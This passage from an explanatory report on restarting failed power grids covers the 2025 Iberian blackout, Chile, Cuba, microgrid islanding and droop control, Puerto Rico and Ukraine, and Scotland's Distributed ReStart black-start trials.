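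Spanish operators then connected the first 400 kV line to Portugal at 20:47 and a southern one, from Puebla de Guzmán to Tavira, at 21:34. REN finished restoring its transmission grid at 00:22, less than six hours after the first line from Spain came in. Portugal finished before Spain, but its grid is much smaller. It might have finished even sooner if either black-start station had worked at the first attempt.

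*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the expert panel's factual report, describes two different restart strategies. Spain began by importing power from its neighbours and added black-start stations later, while Portugal did the reverse. Geography explains much of the difference, since Portugal's grid operator, REN, could not import power until Spain had restored its side of the border.

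### What slowed the restart

Black-start stations failed in Spain as well as Portugal. Certain Spanish stations must provide black start, and operators had based the regional plans on the capabilities that station owners had declared. Several of these stations could not provide it stably on the day, and joined only after receiving voltage from another island, usually one supported by France or Morocco. According to La Moncloa, this slowed the building of the network's "skeleton", which was needed to reconnect customers. The public version omits the stations' names and the details of what went wrong, so outsiders cannot tell how many failed or whether they had a common fault.

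The wording suggests that at least some of them started but could not keep a steady island running. A test like the American one, which only requires a unit to start and energise a busbar, gives little information about whether the unit can sustain an island.

Some lines also tripped repeatedly after operators energised them. At 21:39 Red Eléctrica tried to connect the second of two parallel 400 kV lines to Lindoso in Portugal, but a faulty breaker at the Cartelle substation delayed the connection until 02:37. Another cross-border line, to Alqueva, was out for maintenance when the blackout struck and came back only at 13:39 the next day. Operators could manage without these lines because they had others, but similar problems on the only route to a power station could have stopped a regional restart.

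Customers sometimes stayed without power after voltage returned to their substation. Operators had to wait until there was enough generation to supply the next block of demand. Several distribution companies also found that they could not operate some substations by remote control, even though voltage had returned and they had permission to reconnect customers, so they had to send crews by road. This took longest in thinly populated areas, where companies must visit more substations to restore the same amount of demand.

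Telecommunications problems caused further delay. Control centres had trouble reaching crews in the field, and in at least one case Red Eléctrica's control centre had difficulty contacting a distribution company's centre. The companies eventually solved these problems, but the government committee considered that the restart, which won international praise, might have been even faster without these and other problems.

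### What the panel recommended and what has changed

The expert panel's final report of March 2026 groups its recommendations on restoration under black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the panel wants mandatory black-start tests every three years and after significant changes to a station's protection systems or its automatic voltage regulator, which controls the generator's magnetic field.

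European rules already required a test at least every three years, so the second condition is the more useful addition. A station that passed its last test may behave differently after engineers change the equipment that keeps voltage steady, and an island with one generator depends completely on that equipment. Following the recommendation would show whether a station can support a growing island only if the tests go far enough beyond starting the machine.

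According to Gouverneur's presentation, investigators also had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution companies and generators. This delayed the inquiry, and some information was still missing when the panel published its factual report. The panel's call for closer data exchange therefore matters for restarts as well as for preventing blackouts, since operators can hardly correct a failed black start without a full record of it.

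Portugal has made the clearest change to its restart arrangements. According to The Olive Press (2026), it has extended black-start capability at Tapada do Outeiro to at least 2030 and is adding it at two more sites. If Castelo de Bode keeps its role, REN would have four black-start stations instead of two. More stations would reduce the chance that every first attempt fails, but only if they do not share a weakness, such as the same fuel supply or type of controller.

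Spain's best-known changes aim to prevent another collapse. A year after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2026) reported that many of the recommended measures were under way, such as a new voltage-control service. It has also applied stricter security standards to daily operation since 30 April 2025. A new connection to France under the Bay of Biscay is also advancing. It would strengthen the grid in normal operation and could give Spain another way to bring in power after a blackout, provided its converters can feed a dead network.

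### Chile and Cuba: restarting with little or no help

Chile and Cuba had to restart their grids without help from a strong neighbouring grid. The details below are approximate and come from press coverage at the time, so they are less reliable than the Iberian record.

Chile's national grid collapsed at 15:16 on 25 February 2025, after protective equipment wrongly disconnected a 500 kV line that was carrying about 1,800 MW from the solar-rich north towards the centre. The blackout cut power to about 98% of the population, and the government declared a state of emergency and a night curfew. Chile's grid is a narrow strip some 3,000 km long, and its only link abroad is a small one to Argentina. Operators therefore had to restart it in sections, each from its own power stations, and then join the sections end to end. By late evening roughly half of the eight million affected households had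 power again, and nearly all did by the next morning.

Chile's pace was similar to Spain's, though Chile had little or no outside help. It has many hydroelectric stations in the centre and south, close to its largest cities, and the collapse left its power stations and lines largely undamaged. Its experience suggests that a country with enough self-starting power stations in the right places can restart without a neighbouring grid that still has power, though having one helps greatly.

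Cuba's grid is much harder to restart because it has no connection to another country, and its main power stations are old, burn oil and often break down. On 18 October 2024 its largest unit, the Antonio Guiteras plant, tripped, and the whole grid collapsed. Engineers first built small islands around diesel and fuel-oil engines, gas-fired plants and floating power stations moored offshore. They used these to send start-up power to the larger steam plants, which take many hours to restart. Parts of the restored network collapsed again over the next two days, and operators needed about four days to reconnect the country.

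Cuba had further nationwide blackouts in November and December 2024 and in March and September 2025, making five in eleven months. The March 2025 collapse began with a fault at a Havana substation, and operators took about two days to restore the grid. In September they took about a day. The grid collapsed again more than once in 2026, when Cuba was also short of imported fuel.

A small electrical island can collapse when one of its generators fails, and Cuba had little spare capacity to prevent that. Even after operators had reconnected the whole grid, available generation often covered little more than half of evening demand, so many households went straight from the blackout into scheduled power cuts. In Cuba's case, "full supply" means only that the whole grid is connected again.

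| Case | First supply | Full supply | Outside help | Failed units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, April 2025 | First customers after 34 minutes | Substations after about 16 hours; 99.95% of demand after 18.5 hours | France after 11 minutes, up to 2 GW; Morocco after 31 minutes, up to 900 MW | Several black-start stations; number withheld |
| Portugal, April 2025 | First black-start station after 3 hours 38 minutes | Transmission grid after about 12 hours | From Spain, after 6 hours | Both black-start stations, at first |
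| Chile, February 2025 | Within hours, in sections | Nearly all households by next morning | Little or none | No reliable count |
| Cuba, October 2024 | Small islands within hours | Grid rejoined after about 4 days; power cuts continued | None | The trip of its largest unit began the collapse; parts of the restored network failed again |

The countries differ in too many ways for the table to show how much any single factor mattered. Spain also restarted under fairly favorable conditions. Demand on a mild April day was well below its winter peak, so returning customers added less heating load than they would have in January, and no storm had brought down lines. A country with the same preparations could take much longer in a cold spell.

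The sample also contains no case in which operators are known to have lost their control centres completely. Red Eléctrica's centre stayed in constant contact with REN and tracked each island as it grew, and European operators shared the state of their grids through an online platform, the European Awareness System. The failures of remote control in Spain affected individual substations. Chile may have come closer to losing its control systems, since its largest transmission company, Transelec, reportedly lost remote control of much of its network for part of the restart and had to rely more on staff on site. However, the national coordinator was still working and could direct the restart.

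Manual work therefore filled gaps in a system that mostly functioned. Spain has 680 transmission substations, and its distribution companies have far more. Most substations responded, so crews could drive to the ones that did not.

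## How does a microgrid cut itself off and run alone?

While operators restart a failed grid, a hospital, campus or village can keep some power if it has its own sources and can disconnect from the grid, which is called islanding. A microgrid is a local network designed to do this. It normally runs connected to the grid, but a switch at its boundary can disconnect it so that it runs alone.

Some microgrids cover one customer's site, from a single house to a university. Others include part of the utility's network, such as one line, or a substation and everything it feeds. *Overview of Functional Technical Requirements for Intentional Islands* (Narang, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) cites a US government database that listed 575 installations in October 2021.

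People also use the word "microgrid" for emergency generators and virtual power plants, but neither can separate a local network from the main grid and keep it running. An emergency generator usually supplies only a few circuits, such as exit lights and fire pumps, for a matter of hours. A virtual power plant is software that coordinates batteries and generators across a region, which cannot form an island together because they sit on different lines.

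### From grid connection to island and back

A hypothetical American town centre uses 0.9 MW on an ordinary evening, of which 250 kW is essential. It has a 2 MWh battery with a 1 MW inverter, a 0.5 MW diesel generator and 500 kW of rooftop solar.

A relay at the boundary switch measures voltage and frequency, and opens the switch when either leaves its set range. In an outage, the town's sources also feed the blacked-out neighbourhood outside until the switch opens, and this extra load can overload them in a fraction of a second. A mechanical breaker takes very roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds to open, while a power-electronic switch takes a few milliseconds. Staff can also open the switch on purpose, before a storm or during maintenance.

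One source must now set the voltage and frequency that the grid used to provide. It must also replace whatever power the town was importing. If that was 0.6 MW, the battery has to supply it at once, which a 1 MW inverter can do. If the battery were nearly empty, relays would have to disconnect customers almost immediately, in an order engineers chose beforehand, which is called load shedding. The controls then keep supply and demand in balance until the grid returns.

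To reconnect, the controls match the island's voltage, frequency and phase to the grid's, then close the switch, as operators do when they join two power islands during a national restart. The sources then raise their output gradually. Sites smaller than 500 kVA may instead start their units after random delays, so that thousands of small sources don't return at once.

A town can separate from the grid without customers noticing. This seamless transfer works only if a source that can set voltage is already running with enough spare capacity to replace the lost imports, and the town disconnects quickly and cleanly. If any of these conditions fails, the town loses power and needs a local black start. Staff or automatic controls open the boundary switch and the customers' breakers, start one source, energise the dead local lines and reconnect customers in blocks.

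A local black start takes seconds to minutes, depending on the source. A local generator can typically accept load in blocks of 10–25% of its rating, according to engineers from a British restart project who took questions after a 2020 webinar run by ESIG, an association for grid engineers. The town's diesel generator could therefore take 50 to 125 kW at a time and would need four to nine steps to reach 450 kW. Every microgrid needs black start as a fallback because a seamless transfer can fail, but the American standards that Narang and colleagues reviewed mention it without covering it in detail.

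### Why ordinary rooftop solar shuts down

Most rooftop solar panels stop working in a blackout, even at noon, because their grid-following inverters normally have no voltage wave left to copy.

In rare cases, a group of these inverters could accidentally keep a line energized after it separates from the grid. According to *A Primer on the Unintentional Islanding Protection Requirement in IEEE Std 1547-2018* (Narang, Gonzalez and Ingram, 2022), the panels must be producing almost exactly the active and reactive power that customers on the line are using when it separates. The line and its loads must also resonate near 60 Hz, which gives the inverters a wave to follow.

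Anti-islanding rules exist to stop accidental islands. IEEE 1547-2018, the main American standard for connecting small generators and batteries to local networks, requires these sources to detect such an island and stop feeding it within two seconds, or up to five if the network operator and the owner agree. The source then stays off for a set period, five minutes by default.

Inverters detect an island either passively, by looking for abnormal voltage or frequency or a sudden jump in the wave, or actively, by disturbing the line slightly and measuring the effect. For example, an inverter can keep nudging its frequency in one direction. A large grid holds the frequency steady, but in a small island the frequency moves with the inverter until it leaves the permitted range and the inverter shuts down. Laboratories test this in the hardest case they can create, a load that matches the inverter's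 output and resonates at 60 Hz.

The rule protects line workers, who may believe a live line is dead. It also protects equipment. Many utilities use reclosers, switches that open on a fault and close again after a short pause to see whether the fault has cleared. If an accidental island's frequency differs from the grid's by 0.5 Hz during that pause, the two will be half a cycle out of step after one second. The switch then closes with up to twice the normal voltage across it, and the surge can damage generators, motors and the switch itself.

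The size of the danger to people remains in dispute. A 2002 study for the International Energy Agency estimated the risk of a fatal or harmful shock from a solar island at about one in a billion per person per year, against about one in a million from existing electrical hazards. Narang and colleagues note in their primer that this work is two decades old and may not adequately cover the public or firefighters. Solar power has grown enormously since 2002. Operators now also want inverters to stay connected through brief disturbances, because mass disconnections make the disturbances worse, but the functions that keep inverters connected can make an island harder to detect.

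### What the standard allows for planned islands

IEEE 1547-2018 allows a house or town to run alone. Wherever the standard would require or allow a power source to disconnect, the source may instead form a planned island, provided that the island separates from the rest of the network. Solar panels can therefore supply their owner in a blackout if the site has an isolating switch and something that sets the voltage.

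The standard sorts sources by what they can do, such as run in a planned island or perform a black start. Sources without such a designation may join an island only if its operator permits it, and otherwise must shut down as they would in an accidental island. Operators may widen the voltage and frequency limits or change the droop settings inside the island, but only after it has separated.

The standard covers sources that run in parallel with the grid, so engineers can reasonably argue that it stops applying to a private site once the switch opens. Narang and colleagues disagree, because the standard aims for uniform behaviour whatever the state of the grid. In 2022 they also found no standard for planned islands that include part of the high-voltage grid. This gap matters to anyone who wants to restart the larger grid from local islands.

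Revision of the standard is slow. The 2018 edition was still in force in April 2026, according to IEEE (2026), the engineers' association that publishes it. IEEE's authorisation for the revision expires on 31 December 2026 (IEEE, *Project Authorization Requests (PARs)*, 2026). A draft was close to a public ballot in December 2025 (pv magazine, *Rural electric co-ops form engineering group to evaluate smart inverter standards*, 2025). IEEE 2030.7, the separate standard for microgrid controllers, lapses in December 2027 unless IEEE renews it, according to NRECA (2026), which represents American rural electric cooperatives.

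### Grid-forming inverters and droop

A diesel generator sets voltage and frequency through the rotation of its magnet. A grid-forming inverter instead switches direct current on and off thousands of times a second to build a voltage wave timed by its own internal clock, then supplies whatever current customers draw, up to its limit. A grid-following inverter controls its current and follows the voltage already on the line. Ordinary solar panels use grid-following inverters, so they can add energy to an island only after a grid-forming source is running.

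One grid-forming source alone sets the frequency and covers whatever the other sources do not. Two of them with separate clocks would drift apart, and large currents would flow between them. Droop control, the rule by which governors on a large grid share load without communicating, prevents this too. Each source lowers its frequency slightly as its output rises:

f = f₀ − d × f₀ × P / Pmax

Here f₀ is the frequency with no load, d is the droop, P is the source's output and Pmax is its rating. With 2% droop on a 60 Hz system, a source runs at 60 Hz when idle and 58.8 Hz at full output.

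Suppose the town draws 0.9 MW at night and both the 1 MW battery inverter and the 0.5 MW diesel generator follow this rule. In steady operation both run at the same frequency, and because their droop is also equal, each carries the same fraction of its rating. The total rating is 1.5 MW, so that fraction is 0.9 / 1.5, or 60%. The battery supplies 0.6 MW and the generator 0.3 MW. The frequency settles at 60 − 0.6 × 1.2, or 59.28 Hz.

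The sources reach this point by themselves. If each began with 0.45 MW, the battery would be at 45% of its rating and the generator at 90%. The battery's target frequency would be 59.46 Hz and the generator's 58.92 Hz. The battery's wave would pull ahead, and power flows from a wave that is ahead to one that is behind. Load would therefore shift from the generator to the battery until their frequencies matched. An inverter can respond within a fraction of a second, while a diesel engine takes a few seconds to adjust its fuel.

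The result depends on the droop settings. If someone had set the generator to 4% droop by mistake, the battery would carry 0.72 MW and the generator only 0.18 MW, and the frequency would be 59.14 Hz. The battery would run down sooner, but the island would keep running. Sources share reactive power by a similar rule that lowers voltage as reactive output rises. This sharing is less precise because voltage varies from place to place, while frequency settles at the same value throughout the island.

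Droop leaves the frequency low, which can keep solar panels disconnected. Under the standard's default settings, a disconnected source can't reconnect until the frequency is at least 59.5 Hz. At 59.28 Hz, the town's solar inverters would stay off in the morning unless engineers had changed that limit or something raised the frequency. A 5% droop, common on large generators, would lower the frequency to 57 Hz at full load, and by default ordinary inverters disconnect after five minutes below 58.5 Hz.

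Frequency can also limit solar output. If the battery is full and the panels produce more than the town uses, a grid-forming inverter can raise the frequency above 60 Hz. Modern solar inverters reduce their output as frequency rises, so they don't need instructions or a network connection.

Grid-forming equipment is still maturing. UNIFI, a research consortium funded by the U.S. Department of Energy, has reached the third version of its specification for this equipment (Hoke, *Grid-Forming Technologies*, 2026), and engineers were still writing a recommended practice in 2026 (IEEE PES, 2026). Buyers therefore can't assume that grid-forming products from two manufacturers will work together without testing.

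### What a supervisory controller adds

A supervisory controller is a computer, usually on site, that measures the whole microgrid and adjusts its sources and switches. IEEE 2030.7 makes the control system responsible for balancing supply and demand, holding voltage and frequency, and switching the microgrid between grid-connected and island operation. In the invented town, the controller could shift both droop lines upward by 0.72 Hz, so that the sources would run at 60 Hz and still share the load in the same proportions.

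The table shows one way to divide the work, with local devices handling anything that must happen within a second or two.

| Function | Usually performed by | If the supervisory controller stops |
|---|---|---|
| Open the boundary switch | Relay at the switch | Continues |
| Share load between sources | Droop settings in each source | Continues |
| Bring frequency back to 60 Hz | Supervisory controller | Frequency stays low or high |
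| Emergency load shedding | Low-frequency relays | Continues in a fixed order |
| Save battery charge for the night | Supervisory controller | Battery may run flat unless staff cut demand |
| Schedule the diesel generator | Supervisory controller | Staff start and stop it by hand |
| Match the island to the grid | Supervisory controller, with a synchronism-check relay | Staff adjust the sources, or shut the island down and reconnect it without power |

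Local settings can also keep voltage within limits. At La Plata Electric Association, a cooperative in Colorado, voltage rose too high when members' solar panels produced more than nearby customers used. The cooperative changed a setting that makes inverters reduce output as voltage rises. According to pv magazine, the inverters respond locally, and persuading members to accept less solar income was probably harder than the engineering.

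Some controllers also depend on a cloud service, which may provide weather forecasts, electricity prices, remote monitoring and software updates. If only the cloud service fails, a well-designed microgrid loses these and keeps following its last schedule, but a badly designed one may need the service before anyone can log in or change a setting, or even to approve the switch to island operation. A blackout often takes down telecommunications too, so a microgrid can easily lose the grid and the cloud service together. An owner can test whether the microgrid can island without the service by unplugging the internet connection and then opening the boundary switch.

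Several microgrids can share power if software coordinates them. ORNL, a US national laboratory, has developed an "orchestrator" to manage small microgrids in the Puerto Rican town of Adjuntas as a cluster. If the orchestrator failed, each microgrid should still be able to run alone, provided it kept a full set of local controls.

### Protection when fault current is low

On an island that runs on inverters, a short circuit may not draw enough current to blow a fuse or trip a breaker, because inverters limit their current to protect their own electronics. Relays can also miss short circuits early in a national restart because too little current flows.

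Suppose the invented town's local network runs at 480 volts and connects to the grid through a 1,500 kVA transformer with a typical impedance of 5.75%. A short circuit near the transformer could draw about 30,000 amperes from the grid. The battery inverter's full current is about 1,200 amperes, and it can supply up to 1.2 times that, about 1,440. A breaker set to trip instantly at 5,000 amperes would clear the fault when the grid is connected. On battery power the breaker might not trip for minutes, and the inverter would probably shut down first, blacking out the whole town because of a fault in one building.

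Engineers can respond by keeping a rotating generator running, since it can briefly deliver several times its rated current. They can also install relays that detect low voltage or compare the current entering and leaving a section. Another option is to give each relay a second group of settings for island operation. The engineers at the ESIG webinar said that modern relays allow a second group and that operators can switch groups remotely through SCADA. A relay that changes groups when the boundary switch opens would not need that remote link.

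Studies of British local networks put the minimum fault level on a 33 kV island at 50 MVA, or about 875 amperes. Inverters limited to 1.2 times their rating would need a combined capacity of about 42 MVA to supply that. A rotating generator that can deliver five times its rating would need a rating of only 10 MVA.

Separation can also remove the network's connection to earth. British 33 kV networks are earthed at the transformers that link them to the higher-voltage grid. If an island is cut off from those transformers, a single wire touching the ground may draw too little current for a relay to detect, while the voltage on the other two wires rises. The island then needs its own earthing transformer, which a switch connects when the island separates.

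### How long an island lasts

Batteries determine how long an island can last without fuel or sun. The town's 2 MWh battery can supply the essential 250 kW for eight hours, but it would last just over two hours at the full evening demand of 0.9 MW.

Solar panels extend this less than their rating suggests. A 500 kW array that averages 15% of its rating, counting nights and clouds, supplies about 75 kW on average before losses, or 1.8 MWh a day. If the town keeps using 250 kW, the battery and panels together last about 11 hours on average. To run indefinitely, the town would have to cut its use below 75 kW, less than a third of its essential load. The real limit is lower because storing energy in a battery and taking it out again loses perhaps 10–15% of it. During a week of heavy cloud, when the panels might average 25 kW, a 75 kW load would empty the battery in about 40 hours.

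A diesel generator can supply energy for as long as its fuel lasts. Supplying 250 kW around the clock burns very roughly 1,750 litres a day, so a 10,000-litre tank would be empty in less than six days. The generator also needs oil, filters and someone who can repair it. Long outages in Puerto Rico and Ukraine have tested each of these limits.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricanes Maria and Fiona

Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some customers waited more than a year for power. Few customers had solar panels with batteries, so local power came mostly from diesel. Louis Berger, a contractor for the US Army Corps of Engineers, installed more than 1,600 generators at the peak, according to *Temporary Power Still Vital to Puerto Rican People, Services*, a report in the engineering trade magazine ENR. The Corps had installed 50 in Florida after Hurricane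 Irma.

Six months after the storm, 869 generators were still running and burning about 40,000 gallons (150,000 litres) of diesel a day. At typical efficiency, they produced an average of about 25 kW each and 22 MW in total, roughly 1% of the island's normal demand. Some 500 of them supplied pump stations, which gave many people running water before they had electricity at home. The value of local power after Maria depended much more on which customers received it than on how much there was.

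Nine of the installations were microgrids in which large diesel generators fed the existing local lines through a modified substation. Those on Vieques and Culebra, two smaller islands whose supply lines the storm had damaged, served 10,000 people. A town can therefore run on its own for months, but it needs constant deliveries and labour. Louis Berger had 1,100 technical staff, including subcontractors, working 12½ hours a day, seven days a week. This was more than one person for every generator still in use, although some of the staff were installing or removing equipment.

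Puerto Rico's governor asked for federal help with generators that others had installed, and the government assigned the Corps to maintain and repair them, according to the U.S. Army's *New disaster response mission, USACE team keeps Puerto Rico's generators operational*. Contractors ran repaired generators against an artificial load before sending them out again, because a generator can start normally and still fail at full load. An account from the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit, credits these tests with reducing failures in the field.

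Five years later, Hurricane Fiona tested a different kind of local supply, rooftop solar. By September 2022 Puerto Rico had about 50,000 rooftop solar systems, most with batteries, up from about 5,000 the year before Maria, according to the news site Canary Media. Six days after Fiona, nearly 60% of the territory still had no grid power. Gallucci (2022) reported in *Puerto Rico's solar users are still among 'fortunate few' with power* that hospitals and supermarkets had run out of fuel for their generators.

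By its own figures, Sunnova, a company with 30,000 solar customers there, found that about 97% of their batteries held a stable charge four days after the storm, though this does not show how much power the owners had been able to use. The other 3% would be about 900 households. Some had emptied their batteries overnight during days of heavy cloud, and their systems could not restart when the sun returned because the inverter needed battery power to start. Technicians had to bring portable batteries. Controls that kept a small reserve for restarting would avoid this.

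The microgrids that kept running through Hurricane Fiona were very small. One at Casa Pueblo, a community organisation in Adjuntas, kept its power on for nine days, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *New Tool Connects Multiple Microgrids to Increase Community Resilience* (2023). Another, in the town of Castañer, supplied five businesses. pv magazine (2023) reported that it had 225 kW of solar panels and 500 kWh of storage, but an article republished by Island Innovation described a first phase of 41 kW and 74 kWh across five sites. The smaller figure fits better with the roughly 120 panels mentioned in The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Puerto Rican community battles blackouts with solar power*, since 225 kW would require almost 2 kW from each panel.

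At 15% of its rating, a 41 kW array would average about 6 kW, or a little over 1 kW for each business. That can keep medicines cold, charge phones and run lights. According to the news site Grist, Adjuntas has since completed a larger system of some 700 panels on seven buildings. With panels of the same size, it would average about 36 kW in a town of 17,600 people. That can support shops where people go for help, but could not supply residents' homes.

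### Ukraine since 2022

Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's power system since October 2022, and almost the whole country lost power on 23 November that year. A campaign in 2024 destroyed or damaged about 10 GW of generating capacity, according to *Holding the Grid* (2026), a study by the Ukrainian energy think tank DiXi Group. In several attacks, damage to substations and lines limited supply more than the loss of power stations did. Local generators are useful in that situation because they are on the customers' side of the damage.

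Ukrainian cities have mostly chosen cogeneration, in which a gas engine makes electricity and its waste heat warms homes. City heating systems need electricity for their pumps, so a power cut can stop the heat as well. In a long enough winter outage, pipes and other equipment may break, so that restoring power no longer restores heat. DiXi Group found that this happened in Kyiv in the winter of 2025–26. A small engine that keeps a boiler house and its pumps running can therefore prevent far more damage than its output would suggest.

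Some engines can run with no grid at all. The heating company in Khmelnytskyi has built its own electrical network, which can keep boiler houses running as an island during a blackout, according to an engineer quoted in Komersant's *Distributed stability*. But many local gas engines run only in parallel with the grid and stop when it fails, like ordinary rooftop solar panels. To run alone, a site needs suitable protection, switches and controls, and sources able to support a local network, according to a supplier of such equipment in Interfax-Ukraine's *Energy honeycombs are the most efficient power source absent a grid connection*. Even this supplier, which has an interest in selling island systems, does not claim that they give full energy independence.

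Installing equipment has been easier than putting it into service. In November 2025 Ukraine's heating companies had 182 cogeneration units, 83 of them in full operation (New Eastern Europe, 2025). A check of 137 units donated from abroad found that 41% were not yet in service in March 2026 (Helme, 2026, *Chernivtsi Oblast commissions three mini power plants to keep heat on*). Kyiv had planned 200 MW of cogeneration and had about 60 MW running by August 2026 (ZN.ua, *Київ відзвітував про готовність до зими та обстрілів*). Some of the city's units had been waiting since 2024 (Телеграф, 2026, *У Киева есть резерв на блекауты, но он не работает*). Концур (2026), in *Коли потужності є, а світла немає. Що заважає громадам запустити власну енергетику*, blames the rules for equipment sitting idle in warehouses and lists five bureaucratic barriers to connecting it to the grid.

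The region around Kyiv has moved faster. By January 2026 it had 51 small units totaling nearly 110 MW, and most of them had started in the previous year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian PM*. They average about 2 MW each, enough for a hospital or a water utility. Together they equal about 1% of the capacity Russia destroyed or damaged in 2024. These counts measure capacity in service, not hours of operation without the grid, so they don't show how long any of the units could sustain an island.

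Fifty gas engines could all stop together if they rely on one damaged gas network. In 2025 Russia turned its attacks to Ukrainian gas production and storage, and some attacks temporarily stopped up to 40–50% of daily output, according to government estimates cited by DiXi Group. Diesel reserves would help for a few days, but after that more fuel would have to come by road, as it did in Puerto Rico.

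Hydroelectric stations need no fuel deliveries. Ust-Chorna, a group of four mountain villages in western Ukraine, has three small ones, and residents told reporters that their supply stayed almost uninterrupted through the blackouts of early 2026. The Kyiv Independent's *'This is the future'* (2026) does not make clear whether the villages ran as an island or the stations helped supply a part of the grid that was still live. The stations sell all their electricity to the state, which suggests that they normally run connected to the grid. Downstream, the village of Kalyny still has frequent blackouts. Its residents have opposed a station of their own since 2017, and environmental activists warn of damage to the river and a higher risk of floods.

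## Can small local generators restart the wider grid?

A microgrid restores power only to its own customers. A larger local island could also energise the high-voltage lines above it and send start-up power to other stations. Engineers in Scotland tested this in the Distributed ReStart project, which ran from 2019 to 2023. National Grid ESO, which later became NESO, led the project with the network company SP Energy Networks and the consultancy TNEI.

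In the project's trials, small power stations and a battery energised transmission equipment at up to 400 kV. But the test networks supplied no real customers, and a single small island is too weak for the 400 kV grid's protective relays to work properly. Local generators can therefore begin a restart, but they need help from bigger plants to finish it.

Britain's restart plans had relied on large power stations. Several had closed, and keeping the others on standby was becoming more expensive. Meanwhile, the capacity of controllable generators and batteries on local networks had grown to about 12 GW, and NESO expected it to reach 25 GW by the late 2030s.

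### The anchor generator and its zone

The project's basic unit is the restoration zone, a local network that can run as a power island after a blackout. It usually connects to the high-voltage grid through a grid supply point, a substation that feeds a 33 kV network. That network supplies primary substations, which lower the voltage to 11 kV for the surrounding streets. The project's equipment list for a zone is based on installing new protective relays at five or six primary substations. NESO's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts a typical zone at 50–100 MW.

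Each zone has one anchor generator, which starts without outside power and sets the voltage and frequency. It would typically have a capacity of 10–50 MW. NESO's *Final Findings and Proposals for Electricity System Restoration from DERs* (2023) proposes these requirements (DERs are distributed energy resources, the generators and batteries on local networks):

- Energise its connection to the network within eight hours of an instruction, which may come up to 72 hours after the blackout.
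- Be available at least 90% of the year.
- Run for at least 72 hours at 90% of its rating.
- Be able to start at least three times in succession.
- Keep frequency between 47.5 and 52 Hz as blocks of customers return.

The 72-hour requirement is hard for a battery to meet. The one in the Redhouse trial could supply 8 MW and stored 8 MWh, so at 90% output it would last a little over an hour. Running for 72 hours at that output would take about 520 MWh. NESO says a zone with a battery as its anchor would probably energise another source early and use it to recharge the battery. The zone's reliability would then be limited by that of the second source.

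Other plants provide what NESO calls top-up services. These include extra energy, voltage control, fault current, and rapid changes in output to steady the frequency when customers reconnect. A wind farm might supply energy while a battery provides the rapid changes in output.

The strength of a zone's network limits how many nearby wind and solar farms it can add, because most of them have grid-following inverters, which become unstable on a weak network. Engineers measure this strength by the fault level, the power in MVA that a short circuit would draw. NESO's rule of thumb is that the fault level should be at least three times the rating of the grid-following equipment, so an island with a fault level of 50 MVA could take about 17 MVA of grid-following wind or solar.

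Restarting also gets harder the longer the power is out. The oil in an idle wind turbine's gearbox cools, and in cold weather the turbine may be unable to restart after about eight hours. Substation batteries run down too. NESO proposes that all the substations, relays and telecommunications in a zone should be able to run for 72 hours without grid power, which would mean larger batteries or standby generators at many sites.

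### What the trials energised

Distributed ReStart carried out three sets of live trials. The wind farm test at Dersalloch was a separate project supported by the Scottish Government, but its results were shared with Distributed ReStart.

| Trial | Source that set the voltage | Highest voltage | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dersalloch, October 2020 | Four wind turbines | 275 kV | Energised transmission lines and transformers |
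| Galloway, completed by mid-2022 | Hydroelectric units of 15 and 13 MVA, tested separately | 275 kV | Energised 60 km of 132 kV line and ran an island with two wind farms |
| Chapelcross, completed July 2022 | 45 MW biomass station | 400 kV | Energised a 240 MVA transformer and joined a live 33 kV network |
| Redhouse, June 2023 | 11.6 MVA grid-forming battery | 132 kV | Ran an island with a solar farm and rejoined the grid |

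At Galloway, the 13 MVA Kendoon unit energised two 240 MVA transformers at once, with a combined rating 37 times its own. It could do this because a transformer's rating is the power it can carry, and an idle transformer draws only a small steady current. By the formula used earlier for empty lines, the 60 km of 132 kV line produces about 3 Mvar of reactive power, less than the 4 Mvar or so that a 13 MVA generator can typically absorb. The unit also energised the cables of two wind farms, Glenchamber and North Rhins, and several turbines at each then ran alongside it in a stable island.

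Engineers gave the biomass station at Chapelcross enough demand to run steadily by connecting a 15 MW load bank, which draws a chosen amount of power in place of customers. The station ran as an island, energised 25 km of 33 kV cable and synchronised with the live network. The only 400 kV result NESO lists for it is energising a transformer. Energising a long 400 kV line would be harder, because the line produces 0.64 Mvar of reactive power per kilometre, and about 30 km of it would use up what a 60 MVA generator can typically absorb. The plans for Chapelcross also included running an island with a nearby 46 MW wind farm, but this isn't in NESO's lists of results.

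Transformer inrush repeatedly caused excess voltage, which lasted up to several seconds and tripped the anchor generator in some attempts. To limit this, engineers lowered the generator's voltage before closing the breaker, connected a load bank to damp the disturbance, or used a point-on-wave relay, which closes the breaker at a particular point in the voltage wave. The relay cut the surge to about 10% of its worst value.

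At the Dersalloch wind farm, Siemens Gamesa and ScottishPower Renewables gave four turbines grid-forming controls and used small diesel generators to power the turbines' auxiliary equipment. One method they tested was soft energisation, which raised the voltage gradually over 14.25 seconds. Existing relays couldn't detect a fault at such low voltage, so the network was unprotected at first. Adding a relay function that responds to voltage as well as current could shorten the unprotected period to 3.75 seconds. The turbines also energised equipment at up to 275 kV by closing a breaker at working voltage, so gradual energisation may not always be necessary.

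In May 2017 the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in Southern California, used a battery to start an idle gas-fired power station, according to Energy-Storage.news' *California battery's black start capability hailed as 'major accomplishment'* (2017). The test showed that a battery can replace the usual diesel starter, but starting one station is easier than rebuilding a network. In 2021 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory and the manufacturer GE demonstrated a grid-forming wind turbine of more than 2 MW, and the laboratory was developing black-start strategies for Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands and Aruba, according to a presentation by Gevorgian.

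A wind farm cannot help restart a grid without wind, so a restart plan that depends on one needs an alternative for calm weather. NESO expects some of its restart sources to be available around the clock and gives intermittent ones a supporting role. When the wind is blowing, a wind farm could recharge an anchor battery or supply extra customers.

### Redhouse: a battery as anchor

The Redhouse trial came closest to how a future zone might work, because its anchor was a battery rather than a rotating generator. SP Energy Networks ran the trial from 19 to 28 June 2023 near Glenrothes in central Scotland. The network also included a 5 MVA diesel generator for comparison, a solar farm that supplied about 3 MW, a 5 MVA load bank and a 10.6 km line at 132 kV.

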